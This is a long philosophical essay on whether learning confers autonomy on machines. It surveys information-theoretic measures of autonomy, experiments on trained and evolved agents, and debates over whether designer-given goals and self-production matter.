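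The model shows that an action can be undetermined and still depend on the agent's past. It is less clear that chance adds any control. A machine that always followed its strongest link would depend just as much on its history, and removing the randomness would leave intact whatever autonomy the learning gives.

For van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, learning matters because it gives an individual a past it can use. In their model, three things always influence what an agent does: its *accessible history*, which is what it has learned and achieved as an individual; its *adaptive repertoire*, which is the set of ways it can act and which it can extend; and its environment. The agent's actions also change all three. Anyone who knows what kind of agent it is can predict the range of things it might do, but its own history narrows that range. Likewise, someone who knows the design of the machines at the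 junction can say that each will take the direction it values more, but not which direction that is.

Coscientist, a system built around the language model GPT-4, lacks such a history because it returns to its initial state after each experiment. It plans chemical experiments and carries them out on laboratory equipment, using modules that search the web and technical documentation, run code and control the equipment. It is highly capable, but van Lier and Muñoz-Gil regard it as more like a tool than an agent.

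Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil do think one could call the characters in Smallville genuine agents within the simulation. Park and colleagues, who built this simulated town in 2023, make no such claim. ChatGPT controls each character, and the software records what happens to the character in a growing memory and retrieves relevant entries before each action. Sam Moore, for example, starts out not knowing Latoya Williams, but after they talk, the record of their conversation affects how he behaves when he meets her again. ChatGPT's weights don't change during the simulation. If the characters have the right kind of history, then what matters is whether an individual's past remains available to guide it, and adjusting parameters is only one way to achieve that.

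### The same machine at two levels of description

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) hold that an agent must meet three conditions. *Interactivity* means responding to a stimulus by changing state. *Autonomy*, in their narrow sense, means the ability to change state without a stimulus. *Adaptability* means the ability to change the transition rules that determine how one state leads to another. Learning therefore counts towards adaptability, and they do not claim that it confers autonomy.

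All three conditions apply only at a chosen *level of abstraction*, which is the set of features an observer considers. A machine that the computer scientist Donald Michie described in 1961 shows why the choice of level matters. Menace plays noughts and crosses with about 300 matchboxes, one for each position it can face. Each box contains coloured beads that stand for the possible moves. For each move, the operator picks a bead at random from the box for the current position. When Menace loses, the operator removes the beads that produced its moves. When it draws or wins, the operator adds more beads of the same colours. After enough games, Menace stops losing.

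Someone who watches a single game sees no learning. Someone who watches a long series sees Menace change how it chooses moves, so at this level it is adaptable and qualifies as an agent. Someone who can look into the boxes and read the instructions sees that only the beads change and the procedure stays the same, so at this level Menace is not an agent. The same is true of the machines at the junction. One machine appears to develop a preference for left if the observer cannot see the estimates, but an observer who can see them finds that the rule has always been to take the direction with the higher number.

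Floridi and Sanders put a person and an earthquake in the same class to show what happens when a description leaves out too much, and their three conditions are there to exclude such cases. The example therefore does not support van Lier's objection, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* (2023), that their account is too broad. Figà-Talamanca gives a better counterexample in *From AI to Octopi and Back*, which argues that the tentacles of an octopus also meet the conditions, though we would not normally count each tentacle as an agent comparable to a human being. If that is right, a thing can interact, change by itself and learn while being only part of an agent.

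Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, used the levels of abstraction to argue against the claim that machines can be moral agents. They asked whether a machine that changes its own program could become so autonomous that its designer was no longer responsible for what it did. They compared the user's view of a machine with the designer's view, and imagined that a table controls the machine's behaviour. If the machine cannot modify its table, the designer can see a difference from a human being that the user may miss. They concluded that such a machine is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for its behaviour. They argued that the designer keeps a strong moral responsibility even if the machine can modify its whole table and meets every condition Floridi and Sanders set.

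Their conclusion about responsibility is plausible, but it doesn't fully settle the question of autonomy, because a trainer can remain responsible after control has passed to what he trained. A man who lets a trained guard dog loose may have to answer for a bite, even though the dog decided whom to bite. The designer's view also doesn't show that learning is an illusion. A neuroscientist who knew everything about a child's brain would presumably also see one state follow another according to unchanging laws, and the child would still have learned to read. The designer can, however, see who supplied the learning rule, which an outside observer can easily overlook.

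### Who controls the learning history?

Skinner's view that the environment controls behaviour threatens every version of the case for learning. If the environment supplied the lessons, it controls learned behaviour too. As Boden explains, Skinner concluded that we admire people for achievements that we credit to them but that really came from their surroundings. The machines at the junction seem to support his view. If we swapped their first rewards, their behaviour would swap too. Neither machine chose its reward or the rule that turned the reward into a preference.

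One can accept all this and still deny that the environment controls the machines *now*. The reward is in the past, and one machine goes left today because of the estimate of 0.7 stored inside it. The other machine goes right, though the junction looks the same to it. Learning can therefore move control into a system even if that control began outside it. Boden's history-dependence measures this kind of inner control without assuming that the creature controlled its own past.

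A learner's actions also help determine what it learns from. After the first choice, one machine collects rewards on the left and the other on the right, so each machine's actions give it experiences that the other lacks. The effect is much larger in self-play. Espinosa Leal and colleagues describe a version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, that began with the basic rules and improved by playing against itself. People supplied the rules and defined what counted as winning, but the program's own earlier play produced the positions it learned from.

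Skinner could reply that all of this still follows from the starting conditions, which the program did not choose. But people don't choose their genes or their first teachers either. If an outside origin rules out autonomy, the nurse who sets aside her habit of avoiding quarrels is no more autonomous than a thermostat. Skinner was willing to say something like this about people. Anyone who disagrees must accept that a system can govern itself by means it did not originally choose, and must look for another difference between the nurse and the machines. One possible difference is that the machines can correct a lesson only by receiving further rewards, whereas the nurse can ask herself whether the lesson was a good one.

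Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) raise a narrower objection in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*. They argue that learning systems only optimise outcomes that people specified beforehand, whereas a bacterium keeps adjusting its course to survive. The strength of this contrast depends on whether a goal supplied by a designer can become a system's own, which is a separate question from whether the system learns.

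Formosa and colleagues also describe current language models as static, unable to learn from experience as it happens. This is right about the weights of most models in use, but too strong for a whole chatbot that keeps notes on its user and draws on them a month later. They also use the bacterium as a model of basic agency, while van Lier and Muñoz-Gil deny authentic autonomy to single-celled organisms. The two pairs of standards therefore conflict over some of the simplest living things as well as over machines.

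### Systems that have stopped learning

Suppose the owner of the machine that assigns turning left a value of 0.7 switches off its updating. The next time the machine reaches the junction, it goes left, as it would have done otherwise. Switching off updating makes no difference until after the next reward, so it is hard to see how doing so could make this choice any less the machine's own. Similarly, a woman with severe amnesia, who can no longer form lasting memories of new events, can still turn down a dish she has hated since childhood.

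The claim that autonomy requires learning could therefore mean that a system must *have learned* or that it must *still be learning*. The machine with its updating switched off meets Russell and Norvig's criterion, because it acts on estimates it learned from experience. It fails Floridi and Sanders's adaptability condition, because its rules can no longer change. Espinosa Leal and colleagues would also reject it, because they hold that a system cannot count as autonomous without interactive learning and the ability to improve itself. They expect a neural network that has only learned from historical data to fail this test.

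The stricter requirement has a practical basis, because continued learning helps keep behaviour responsive to a changing world, which Boden also required. If going left is no longer rewarded, a machine that is still learning lowers its estimate from 0.7 to 0.35 after one unrewarded attempt and goes right the next time. A machine that has stopped learning keeps going left, much as the beetle goes through the motions of plugging its nest when the ball is missing. But a temporary state can sometimes keep behaviour responsive too. A language model with fixed weights can change its plan when a user reports that a road is closed, provided the report is still in the context.

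Even the weaker requirement, that a system must have learned, is open to doubt. An engineer could type the values 0.7 and 0.4 into a newly built machine. It would then go left and, if its updating were on, respond to every later reward just as the experienced machine would. By Russell and Norvig's criterion, the new machine starts out with less autonomy because its estimates are built-in knowledge. But if autonomy depends only on how a system works now, the two machines are equally autonomous. On that view, learning is a good way to acquire a mechanism that could in principle have come from elsewhere.

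Software companies routinely copy trained networks, and one set of weights may serve a vast number of chatbot conversations at once. If a chatbot's "own experience" is what has happened to the network, all these conversations draw on a single history and differ only in their contexts. If it is what has happened in this conversation, or with this user, most of what controls the replies came from outside that experience. Russell and Norvig wrote about a single agent that keeps what it learns, and their criterion can't be clearly applied to a chatbot until someone decides what counts as the agent.

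### Necessary, sufficient or contributing

Some kinds of autonomy do not require learning. The landmine has operational independence without it, and a temporary state gives the evolved robots some self-determination. What van Lier and Muñoz-Gil call authentic autonomy does require learning, but only because they define it that way.

Learning is also not *sufficient* for autonomy in any demanding sense. The machines at the junction learn, but everything each has learned fits into two numbers. They cannot change the updating rule or the reward, and they contain no representation of a principle they could endorse.

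Learning can contribute to autonomy by shifting control from the designer's starting values and the immediate surroundings to a record inside the machine, which makes its behaviour more history-dependent. Experimenters have begun to measure such shifts while networks train. But learning does not always increase autonomy. If a designer rewards a robot for copying whatever the nearest person does, that person controls its movements more completely as it learns, and it may end up less autonomous than when it moved at random. Users of Microsoft's chatbot Tay exploited a similar weakness in 2016. If the robot learned instead to copy only people whose example had served it well before, two robots with different pasts would respond differently to the same person, and each would be guided a little more by its own experience.

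## Measuring how far a system determines its own states

A robot becomes more guided by its own experience when it learns to copy only the people whose example has served it well. Several researchers have tried to measure how much more, and most of their measures develop the idea that a system determines its own states to the extent that its present state helps an observer predict its next one. An observer can predict whether a doorbell will ring by knowing only whether anyone is pressing the button, but predicting what a thermostat will do may require knowing whether the heating is already on as well as the room temperature.

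### Entropy and mutual information

These measures come from information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948. The *entropy* of a variable X is the uncertainty about its value, measured in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times out of ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, and a coin that always lands heads has none.

*Mutual information*, I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y), is the average amount by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X. H(X) is the uncertainty about X before learning Y, and H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty that remains afterward. When someone flips a fair coin, seeing the top is enough to know what is on the underside, so the two sides share 1 bit of information. Two separate coin flips share 0 bits.

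*Conditional mutual information*, I(X; Y | Z), is the amount by which Y reduces uncertainty about X for someone who already knows Z. If a thermostat switches the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21, and the room temperature is known, knowing whether the heating is on now helps predict whether it will be on next only between those two temperatures. If the room spends a quarter of its time in that range, with the heating on for half of that time, the thermostat's present state adds 1 bit a quarter of the time, or 0.25 bits on average.

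### Dividing the credit between system and environment

The tentative measure that appeared alongside Boden's 2008 article came from Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues, in *Autonomy: an information theoretic perspective*. Let Sₙ be the state of the system at step n and Eₙ the state of its environment. Their measure is

Aₘ = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ | Eₙ, Eₙ₋₁, …, Eₙ₋ₘ).

This is how much the system's present state helps to predict its next state once we know the environment's present state and its m previous states. The thermostat's 0.25 bits is its A₀.

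Bertschinger and colleagues recommend Aₘ for systems that cannot influence their environment. Suppose a woman writes down every evening what she will do the next day, and then does it. Anyone who has read her notebook can predict her day, so her A₀ is 0 if the notebook is part of her environment. Yet she wrote every line of it. When a system has full control over its environment, they therefore ignore the environment and use

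A* = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ).

Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, show that the two measures divide the same total in different ways:

I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ, Eₙ) = A* + I(Sₙ₊₁; Eₙ | Sₙ) = A₀ + I(Sₙ₊₁; Eₙ).

The total on the left measures how well the system and its environment together predict the system's next state. Some of that information may be available from either one alone. A* includes all of this shared information, while A₀ attributes it to the environment.

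The term I(Sₙ₊₁; Eₙ | Sₙ) is the new information that flows from the environment into the system. If it is zero, the system is *informationally closed*. A clock in a sealed case is closed in a trivial way, because it has nothing to do with its surroundings. A garden lamp on a timer that switches at every dusk and dawn is more interesting. Its state predicts its next state perfectly, so no new information flows in, but its state also matches what is happening outside. *Non-trivial informational closure* (NTIC) is the difference

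NTIC = A* − Aₘ,

which for m = 0 equals I(Sₙ₊₁; Eₙ) − I(Sₙ₊₁; Eₙ | Sₙ). For an observer who doesn't know the time of day, the lamp's A* is 1 and its A₀ is 0, so its NTIC is 1.

*Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality* (Seth, 2010) offers a version that is easier to apply to continuous data such as temperatures or speeds. An analyst predicts a variable from the past of its environment, then again with the variable's own past included. The variable's *G-autonomy* is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the first prediction's error variance to the second's. If including the variable's own past reduces the error variance from 4 to 1, its G-autonomy is ln 4, or about 1.39. In Seth's simulations of predation, evolutionary adaptation increased autonomy.

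Barnett, Barrett and Seth showed in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables* that linear prediction and the information-theoretic kind agree when the variables follow a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution. For other variables the two can differ widely, because linear prediction only adds up weighted past values.

### Five toy systems

A few simple systems help show what the scores depend on. Suppose the environment is a fair coin flipped at every step.

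- The *copier* takes on the result of the latest flip.
- The *frozen bit* starts as 0 or 1 at random and never changes.
- The *recorder* stores the last two flips.
- The *private recorder* stores the last two flips of another coin, which is inside the system.
- The *toggle* is a lamp, on or off at random to begin with, that changes over whenever the flip is heads.

| System | A₀ | A₁ | A* |
|---|---|---|---|
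| Copier | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Frozen bit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Recorder | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Private recorder | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Toggle | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The recorder's next state will consist of the current flip and the previous one, which its present state already contains. The present state therefore gives 1 bit of information about the next state to someone who knows only the current flip, but none to someone who knows both flips, so A₁ is 0.

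The frozen bit never does anything, yet it scores 1 however much of the environment's history we take into account. A high score can therefore reflect rigidity. Boden also required behaviour to respond to the situation, and these formulas don't measure that.

The private recorder also scores 1 for every m, just for remembering noise. Farnsworth's *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified* would exclude the recorder, because one of the paper's conditions for agency is that a non-random process inside the agent generates the agent's "will". Kolchinsky and Wolpert, in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (2018), define a narrower quantity, which counts only the information a system needs about its environment to continue existing. Information about where to find food counts for a bacterium that would starve without it,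 but the private recorder's memory doesn't count because it concerns nothing outside the recorder. This standard is a poor guide to what learning adds to a machine that a technician keeps running, because such a machine could learn a great deal that makes no difference to its survival.

The recorder and the private recorder differ only in whether the coin is inside the system's boundary. If we redraw the recorder's boundary to include the coin, its A₁ rises from 0 to at least 1. Bertschinger and colleagues acknowledged that the distinction between system and environment is less simple than it seems. One of their test cases was the glider in the Game of Life, a pattern that occupies different cells as it moves across a grid. An observer has to decide whether the system is the moving pattern or a fixed group of cells.

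Krakauer and colleagues prove that widening a system's boundary never lowers A₀ or A*. A chatbot together with its stored notes therefore scores at least as high as its network alone, whatever the notes contain. The researchers use this result to look for natural boundaries. An investigator adds variables to the system until new ones no longer help to predict its future. Adding an animal's metabolism to a description of its movements would help, but adding a second animal's limbs probably wouldn't.

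The toggle raises a different problem because neither its current state nor whether it is flipped gives any information about its next state alone, but together they determine it. Bertschinger and colleagues concede that in such cases we can't attribute the result to the system or the environment alone. The toggle has an A₀ of 1, but its NTIC is −1, and an analyst using linear prediction would find no G-autonomy in it.

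*Partial information decomposition* separates the kinds of information that A₀ and A* combine. It divides the information about the next state into parts that only the system's state provides (unique to the system), only the environment provides (unique to the environment), either provides (shared), and only the two together provide (synergistic). A₀ is the system's unique part plus the synergistic part, and A* is the system's unique part plus the shared part. The 1 bit of information is entirely unique to the system in the frozen bit, entirely synergistic in the toggle, and entirely shared in the timed garden lamp. Researchers have not agreed on how to calculate these parts for more complicated systems.

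### What happens to the scores in training

*Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment* (Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues, 2022) measures how the scores change as a reinforcement learner improves. Snapshots of the agent were taken during training, and each was scored as a machine that had stopped learning. The scores therefore describe the result of learning up to that point rather than the learning process.

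In the first experiment, the agent moved about a five-by-five grid. Food could appear in any corner, and the agent received 10 points for reaching it and lost 1 point for every move. At each step the food had a fixed chance of vanishing. When that chance was 4%, the best policy was always to go after the food, but at 10% it was better to pursue only food that was close. The agent began training with random moves and ended with the best possible policy.

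The agent had no memory of its own, so Ingel and colleagues had to decide what to treat as its internal state. They first tried its location, but the results were hard to interpret because a location is partly an internal state and partly just where the agent is. They settled on the set of corners the agent might be heading for, which they regard as indicating its intention. The scores therefore measure how far the agent's current set of possible destinations predicts its next set.

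Both A₀ and A* fell as the policy improved, while NTIC and the shared information rose. When the food seldom vanished, the unique information ended at 0 because the trained agent always followed the food. Ingel and colleagues suggest that a good policy leaves an agent less freedom than a bad one. In their discussion section, however, they describe the autonomy scores as rising for most of the training and dropping near the end. In both descriptions, the scores fall as the agent approaches its best policy.

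Whether this agent lost autonomy depends on which part of the information we count. Since the agent affects its environment by eating the food, A* is supposed to be the right measure, and A* fell. But Ingel and colleagues also propose that shared information may be a better measure for agents that drive their environment, and shared information rose. However, shared information is high both when an agent controls its surroundings and when its surroundings control it. In the grid, food appears at random places and the agent runs to it, which looks more like following than control.

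The second experiment removed the agent's influence on its environment, so A₀ was the appropriate measure. The environment repeated the pattern 2, 1, 1, and the agent scored a point each time it produced the current symbol and lost 0.9 for each mistake. At each step, the symbol was hidden with probability h. The agent was a neural network with a memory that carried over from step to step, and Ingel and colleagues treated this memory as its internal state. To make the calculation possible, they sorted the memory's values into 15 equal intervals. They tested 11 values of h, from 0 to 1, and trained the agent from 30 random starting points for each.

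An agent that can always see the pattern only needs to copy it. A₀ made up a small part of the total information about the agent's next state when h was 0.5 or less, and most of it when h was above 0.5. This share rose almost steadily as observations became scarcer, even though A₀ itself fell, because the total fell faster. The claim that these agents became more autonomous therefore depends on dividing A₀ by the total. This ratio measures how much of the predictable part of an agent's behaviour comes from within.

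Ingel and colleagues then disturbed the environment. In one test they replaced a fifth of the visible symbols with wrong ones. Among agents trained with mostly hidden symbols, those with more unique information tended to do better, presumably because they relied on memory rather than on what they saw. In another test the pattern changed to 2, 2, 2. Most agents copied the new symbols when they could see them. When they couldn't, they went back to 2, 1, 1, because the memory that let them act without observations still held the old pattern.

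Learning can therefore raise or lower the scores. It lowered them in the grid because the food's position was a good guide to action. In the other task, it raised the share due to memory because the agent often had no other information to act on.

### Whether memory counts

In *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, Albantakis (2021) evolved agents instead of training them. Each agent was a tiny network of on-off units, with four or five sensors, three motor units and up to four hidden units in between. The agents had to follow a path on which symbols showed when to turn left or right. Random mutation could change both the wiring and what each unit did, so networks that solved the task could be very different inside.

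The task had three versions. In the first, the two turn symbols always had the same meaning. In the second, their meanings changed at random from trial to trial, so an agent did best if it found out which symbol meant left and remembered it. The third also had changing meanings, but with four possible symbols. Albantakis ran evolution 50 times for each version and took one agent from the end of each run. All 50 agents completed every path when the meanings were fixed, 31 did when two symbols changed meaning, and 16 did when there were four. She compared these 97 successful agents.

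Albantakis used the agents' sensor readings in place of the environment and took four past readings into account. She numbers the measure from 1, so her A₄ is A₃ in the original notation. The score was about 0 bits for agents that had not needed to remember what the symbols meant and about 1 bit for the others, with very little variation within each version. Albantakis thinks that when there were two changing symbols, the bit probably recorded which one meant left. This explanation is less certain with four symbols, because two of the 16 agents had no working connection to either symbol sensor, so any bit they stored must have concerned something else.

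It is debatable whether this bit should count as autonomy. The agent learned the meaning of the symbol from its environment during the trial, and Albantakis expects that the score might fall to zero if the calculation included more past readings. The thermostat's 0.25 bits would vanish too, because a long enough record of the room's temperature shows whether it last reached 19 or 21 degrees, and so whether the heating is on.

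The same thing happens to learning machines, such as the two that came to a junction, picked a direction at random and then learned from different rewards. Anyone who knows their design, their starting values and every reward they have received can work out their present estimates, except for whatever depends on the random picks. If we take the whole history into account, those picks are all that remains of the machines' self-determination. Albantakis notes more generally that, for large m, Aₘ may capture only the random noise in a system's own parts.

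The choice of m therefore reproduces the disagreement between Simon, who treated memory as part of the environment, and Boden, who treated it as part of the creature. With a small m, the measure attributes a system's memories to the system, while with a large m it attributes them to the environment they came from. In a 2009 summary of the work, Bertschinger reported a close relationship between autonomy and memory. Albantakis argues that memory frees a system from its *immediate* surroundings, so although we may sometimes want to discount it, we should not discount it altogether.

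Her position seems right, because surroundings that taught a system something in the past need not be controlling it now. With a small m, the measure tests whether a system can act independently of its current surroundings, which machines and people can do to different degrees. If m is very large, it tests whether the system is free of any influence from its past, and a system that passed that test would have learned nothing.

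### Watching a system and intervening in it

All the scores so far come from watching a system in its normal surroundings, which can leave it unclear how the system works. A second garden lamp beside the timed one might have a light sensor instead of a timer. Both lamps would go on at dusk and off at dawn, and even after watching them for years, an observer would calculate an A* of 1, an A₀ of 0 and an NTIC of 1 for each.

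Now suppose someone switches both lamps on at noon. At dusk, the lamp with the sensor stays on, as it should. The timer reverses the lamp's current state, so the timed lamp goes off and will be off every night until somebody corrects it. The intervention shows that the timed lamp's state determines its next state and that the state of the lamp with the sensor does not.

Bertschinger and colleagues proposed a "causal" version of their measure for this purpose. An investigator who knows how the parts interact works out what would happen if someone set the system's state independently of the environment, instead of observing which states occur together. The timed lamp then scores 1 and the lamp with the sensor scores 0. This removes the ambiguity, but it gives the higher score to the lamp that can't correct itself.

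Albantakis used a form of this measure in which every possible state is equally likely, including states that the agent never enters on its own. The causal scores were still higher on average for agents that had evolved in the versions that required memory. But they varied considerably among successful agents from the same version, whose scores from observation had been nearly identical.

She also measured how far the immediate causes of an agent's movements lay in its hidden units rather than its sensors. This varied widely in all three versions and did not correlate with any of the other proposed measures of autonomy. One agent's movements came largely from its hidden units, but those units had little influence on their own next states. Another agent showed roughly the reverse, so an agent can determine its own internal states without those states doing much to determine its actions.

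Another causal measure, *integrated information* or Φ, comes from a theory of consciousness. It estimates how far a system's parts constrain one another as a whole, by comparing the intact system with versions in which noise replaces some of the connections. Φ can be positive only if the system has loops in which different units influence each other, so it is 0 by definition when connections run only one way, from sensors through to motors. Albantakis found networks with and without such loops among the successful agents in every version of the task, so one agent that completed every path could have a positive Φ while another had a Φ of 0.

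### Whether implementation should matter

Albantakis accepts the consequence that two systems with equivalent behaviour may differ greatly in their autonomy. She sees little reason to rely on observation when the full mechanism is available, as it is for her networks. She also argues that autonomy requires a unified system, which scores based on observation may fail to identify. Two thermostats in different houses, described as one system, would score twice as much as one thermostat if their rooms warmed and cooled independently, but their joint Φ would be 0 because nothing unites them.

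Other researchers see it as an advantage that a measure does not depend on mechanism. Krakauer and colleagues compare their approach with the theory of natural selection, which applies to very different organisms because it is not tied to any one mechanism. They want to find individuals among cells, colonies or societies without knowing in advance how each is built. Biehl and Kanai (2020), in *Non-trivial informational closure of a Bayesian hyperparameter*, take up an earlier suggestion that NTIC could capture modelling in an abstract sense, whatever the system's internal structure and whether or not it contains explicit representations. They examine a simple learner that updates its estimate of a probability distribution as data arrive.

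The hard case in this dispute is a pair of machines that would respond identically to every possible sequence of inputs and differ only in their wiring. The two garden lamps do not settle the dispute, because they behave alike in normal conditions but differently after someone interferes with them. Albantakis's results do not isolate the hard case either. Her agents completed the same paths, but she reports that they used a variety of strategies, which may explain some of the variation in their causal scores.

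Russell and Norvig denied any autonomy to a machine that looks up its actions in a table, even though such a table can reproduce the behaviour of any agent. Anyone who agrees with them must think that autonomy depends on how a machine produces its behaviour. It does not follow that autonomy depends on loops between the machine's units, since a machine could estimate the value of each option and choose the best one without them. Anyone who thinks it does would need to explain why adding a loop that left every choice unchanged would make those choices more the machine's own.

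What to measure also depends on the purpose. An engineer who wants to know whether a robot will cope when its camera fails needs to measure how it behaves under disturbance, and can ignore differences in wiring that would never affect its behavior. Those differences are harder to ignore for a philosopher asking whether the robot is a single thing that could govern itself.

### Larger networks

Exact calculations soon become impossible as a network grows. A network of 20 on-off units has about a million possible states, and a table of the transition probabilities between them has about a trillion entries. With 300 units, there are more states than atoms in the observable universe. Observational scores need only the states that occur, but also enough data to estimate how often each one follows another. Ingel and colleagues estimated their scores from 600 time steps per snapshot. Their method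 also requires a system to have separate, countable states, so they reduced the agent's memory to 15 values, which must have discarded some of its contents.

Another way to reach larger systems is to simplify the network. Aguilera and Di Paolo (2018), in *Integrated Information and Autonomy in the Thermodynamic Limit*, calculated a modified form of integrated information for networks of infinite size. Each unit is in one of two states and tends to match the others, with a strength J. The average state m of the whole network then follows a simple rule:

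m(t) = tanh(J m(t − 1)).

Any majority among the units dies away if J is below 1, while the units settle into a lasting majority if J is above 1. Integrated information grows without limit as J approaches 1, where a small disturbance has the largest effect. Aguilera and Di Paolo suggest that a living system has to stay near such a tipping point to remain integrated as it grows. Their solution works because all the units in a region have the same connections. This shortcut is not available for a trained neural network, because training gives its units very different connections.

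In *Spiking neural networks produce informational closure by stimulus avoidance*, Masumori and Ikegami (2023) studied networks whose units communicate in brief pulses, as nerve cells do. They found that networks that avoid stimuli can become informationally closed, which is further evidence that a system's own activity can reduce its dependence on new input. But a system can also become closed by losing contact with its surroundings, so closure does not always mean more control.

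None of these scores measures whether a system generated its own mechanism, and Albantakis leaves self-generation outside the scope of her comparison. Her networks evolved over many generations but stayed fixed during each agent's life, and an agent would get the same score if someone had wired the same network by hand.

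## Whether goals given by a designer can become a system's own

Boden illustrated self-generation, the second dimension of autonomy, mostly with behaviour such as flocking, but a system might generate at least four things:

- *Its behaviour*, meaning what it does in a given situation.
- *Its subgoals*, meaning what it aims for as a step towards something else.
- *Its final goals*, meaning what it aims for without any further purpose.
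- *Itself*, meaning the parts and the boundary that make it a distinct thing.

### One learner and its reward

A simple reinforcement learner can generate the first two without the others. For example, a robot might have to deliver a parcel to a room behind a locked door, with the key at the other end of the corridor, four moves from the door. The designer gives the robot a reward of 1 for delivering the parcel and 0 for everything else, and sets the discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less, to 0.9. At first the robot moves at random. After enough practice, it fetches the key, returns to the door and delivers the parcel, although nobody programmed that route.

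Nobody programmed the robot to value the key either. When delivery is n moves away, the reward is worth 0.9ⁿ⁻¹. A robot that has just picked up the key needs five more moves, four back to the door and one through it, so its situation is worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. A robot at the locked door without the key needs nine moves, so its situation is worth only 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. Fetching the key has therefore become a subgoal, and the robot will walk away from the door to do it.

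By contrast, the designer sets the reward, and the robot's learning cannot alter it. If the designer changes it from 1 to −1, further training will teach the robot to leave the door shut, and the key will lose its value. Everything the robot generated therefore depended on the reward.

Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish whether a system evaluates its own behaviour from whether the standards it uses come from the system itself. A program that learns from labelled examples does no evaluating, because people supply the right answers. A thermostat-like controller continuously compares its present state with a target, and a reinforcement learner can judge a whole course of action by what it led to later. Each of these systems does more of its own evaluation than the one before, but in all three somebody outside the system has set the standard.

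### Engineered values and manipulated people

The philosopher Alfred Mele invented a case that seems to show why the source of a standard matters. Ann and Beth are equally talented philosophers. Ann works twelve hours a day and enjoys almost all of it. Beth has decided, after years of reflection, that many things matter more than philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, so he secretly hires brainwashers to replace Beth's values with Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann, and when she reflects on her new life she approves of it. Mele holds that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although their minds are now alike in every relevant way. If he is right, autonomy depends on how people acquired their values as well as on how they think now.

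*Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (Hakli and Mäkelä, 2016) applies this to robots. Philosophers often argue that robots lack some capacity that moral responsibility requires, and engineers reply that they will build it into the next generation. Hakli and Mäkelä avoid that exchange by granting robots all such capacities, including consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect critically on their values. They argue that such a robot might still not be autonomous, because programming its character is more like what the dean did to Beth than like the way people normally acquire values.

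One might object that Beth had values for the brainwashers to destroy, while a new robot has none. Mele also considered a case like the robot's, in which a devil creates an agent with certain values already in place. The devil hasn't overridden anything, but Mele thinks these values may still be *compelled*. A value is compelled if the agent's own psychology prevents it from voluntarily bringing about the conditions for shedding that value, and the agent did not arrange this itself.

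A robot's reward function appears to be a goal given to it from outside. A robot with no objective would do nothing, not even learn, so somebody has to supply at least one. Learning won't remove this objective, because the objective directs the learning. Hakli and Mäkelä conclude that it makes no difference whether a robot learns or comes fully programmed, since in either case its actions stem from a value it never acquired for itself. Even a robot able to choose its own reward might have no reason to change it. If a robot rewarded for delivering parcels compared that reward with one for sorting books, and judged both by how many parcels it would deliver, it would keep the one it had.

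### Whether people are any different

Like Skinner's argument about learning, this argument seems to imply that nobody is autonomous, since people do not choose their genes or upbringing either. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that only certain kinds of outside influence rule out autonomy.

It is hard to say which kinds, however. The presence of a designer can't be what matters, because compulsion in Mele's sense does not need an agent behind it. The timing can't be what matters either, because Mele extends the devil case to agents whose values someone engineers after they come into existence but before they have any control over their mental lives, and a strict upbringing looks much like that. The remaining difference is that people can often shed the values of a strict upbringing later.

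Hakli and Mäkelä illustrate this with a soldier's son who absorbs his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a couple of years of killing he grows uncomfortable, starts to question the army's aims and his own, goes through a crisis and ends up as a peace activist. They doubt that we can even imagine a robot changing like this, for example one that got bored with factory work and now does mathematics.

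The mercenary used some of his values to overturn others. He presumably felt uncomfortable because he had some concern for other people, and he didn't choose that concern any more than he chose his father's opinions. The parcel robot can do something similar with its subgoals. If someone leaves the door unlocked, the robot will learn to ignore the key. But it has nothing it can use to judge its reward. A second reward would not help if a fixed formula added the two together, because the sum would work as a single reward.

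Being unable to give up a value is also weak evidence that the value is not one's own. Most parents could not stop caring about their children by any means they would be willing to use, and few would conclude that the caring is not theirs. We may be more inclined to say that it is part of who they are.

So the argument from origin seems to prove less than Hakli and Mäkelä want. It gives a good reason to deny that the reward is the parcel robot's own, but that reason is the robot's inability to assess the reward, not the reward's origin. A machine designed with many values, each of which it could revise in light of the others, would be in much the same position as the mercenary. Approving of a desire may still not be enough to make it one's own, as Beth's approval of her new life suggests.

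### Systems that produce themselves

Biology suggests how something could have goals that nobody assigned to it. A bacterium's metabolism makes its membrane, and the membrane holds the ingredients of the metabolism together, so if either fails, the other does too. In the 1970s Varela and his fellow biologist Humberto Maturana called this kind of self-production *autopoiesis*. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produce components, which keep regenerating the network and mark it off as a distinct unit.

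Varela later looked for a wider concept that would not require physical production. In 1979 he proposed that "every autonomous system is organizationally closed", meaning that its processes depend on one another to exist and together make up a recognisable unit. *Organisational closure* is unrelated to informational closure. A cell is organisationally closed even though it takes in food and signals all the time. A clock in a sealed case is informationally closed, but it is not organisationally closed because none of its gears makes or maintains the others.

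Froese and colleagues use this idea to divide theories of autonomy into two groups. Theories of *behavioural autonomy* concern how stably or flexibly a system deals with its environment, even if a designer decided what the system is. Theories of *constitutive autonomy* require the system to establish its own identity. The Perseverance rover has a good deal of behavioural autonomy, but it plays no part in making or repairing itself as a unit, so it has no constitutive autonomy.

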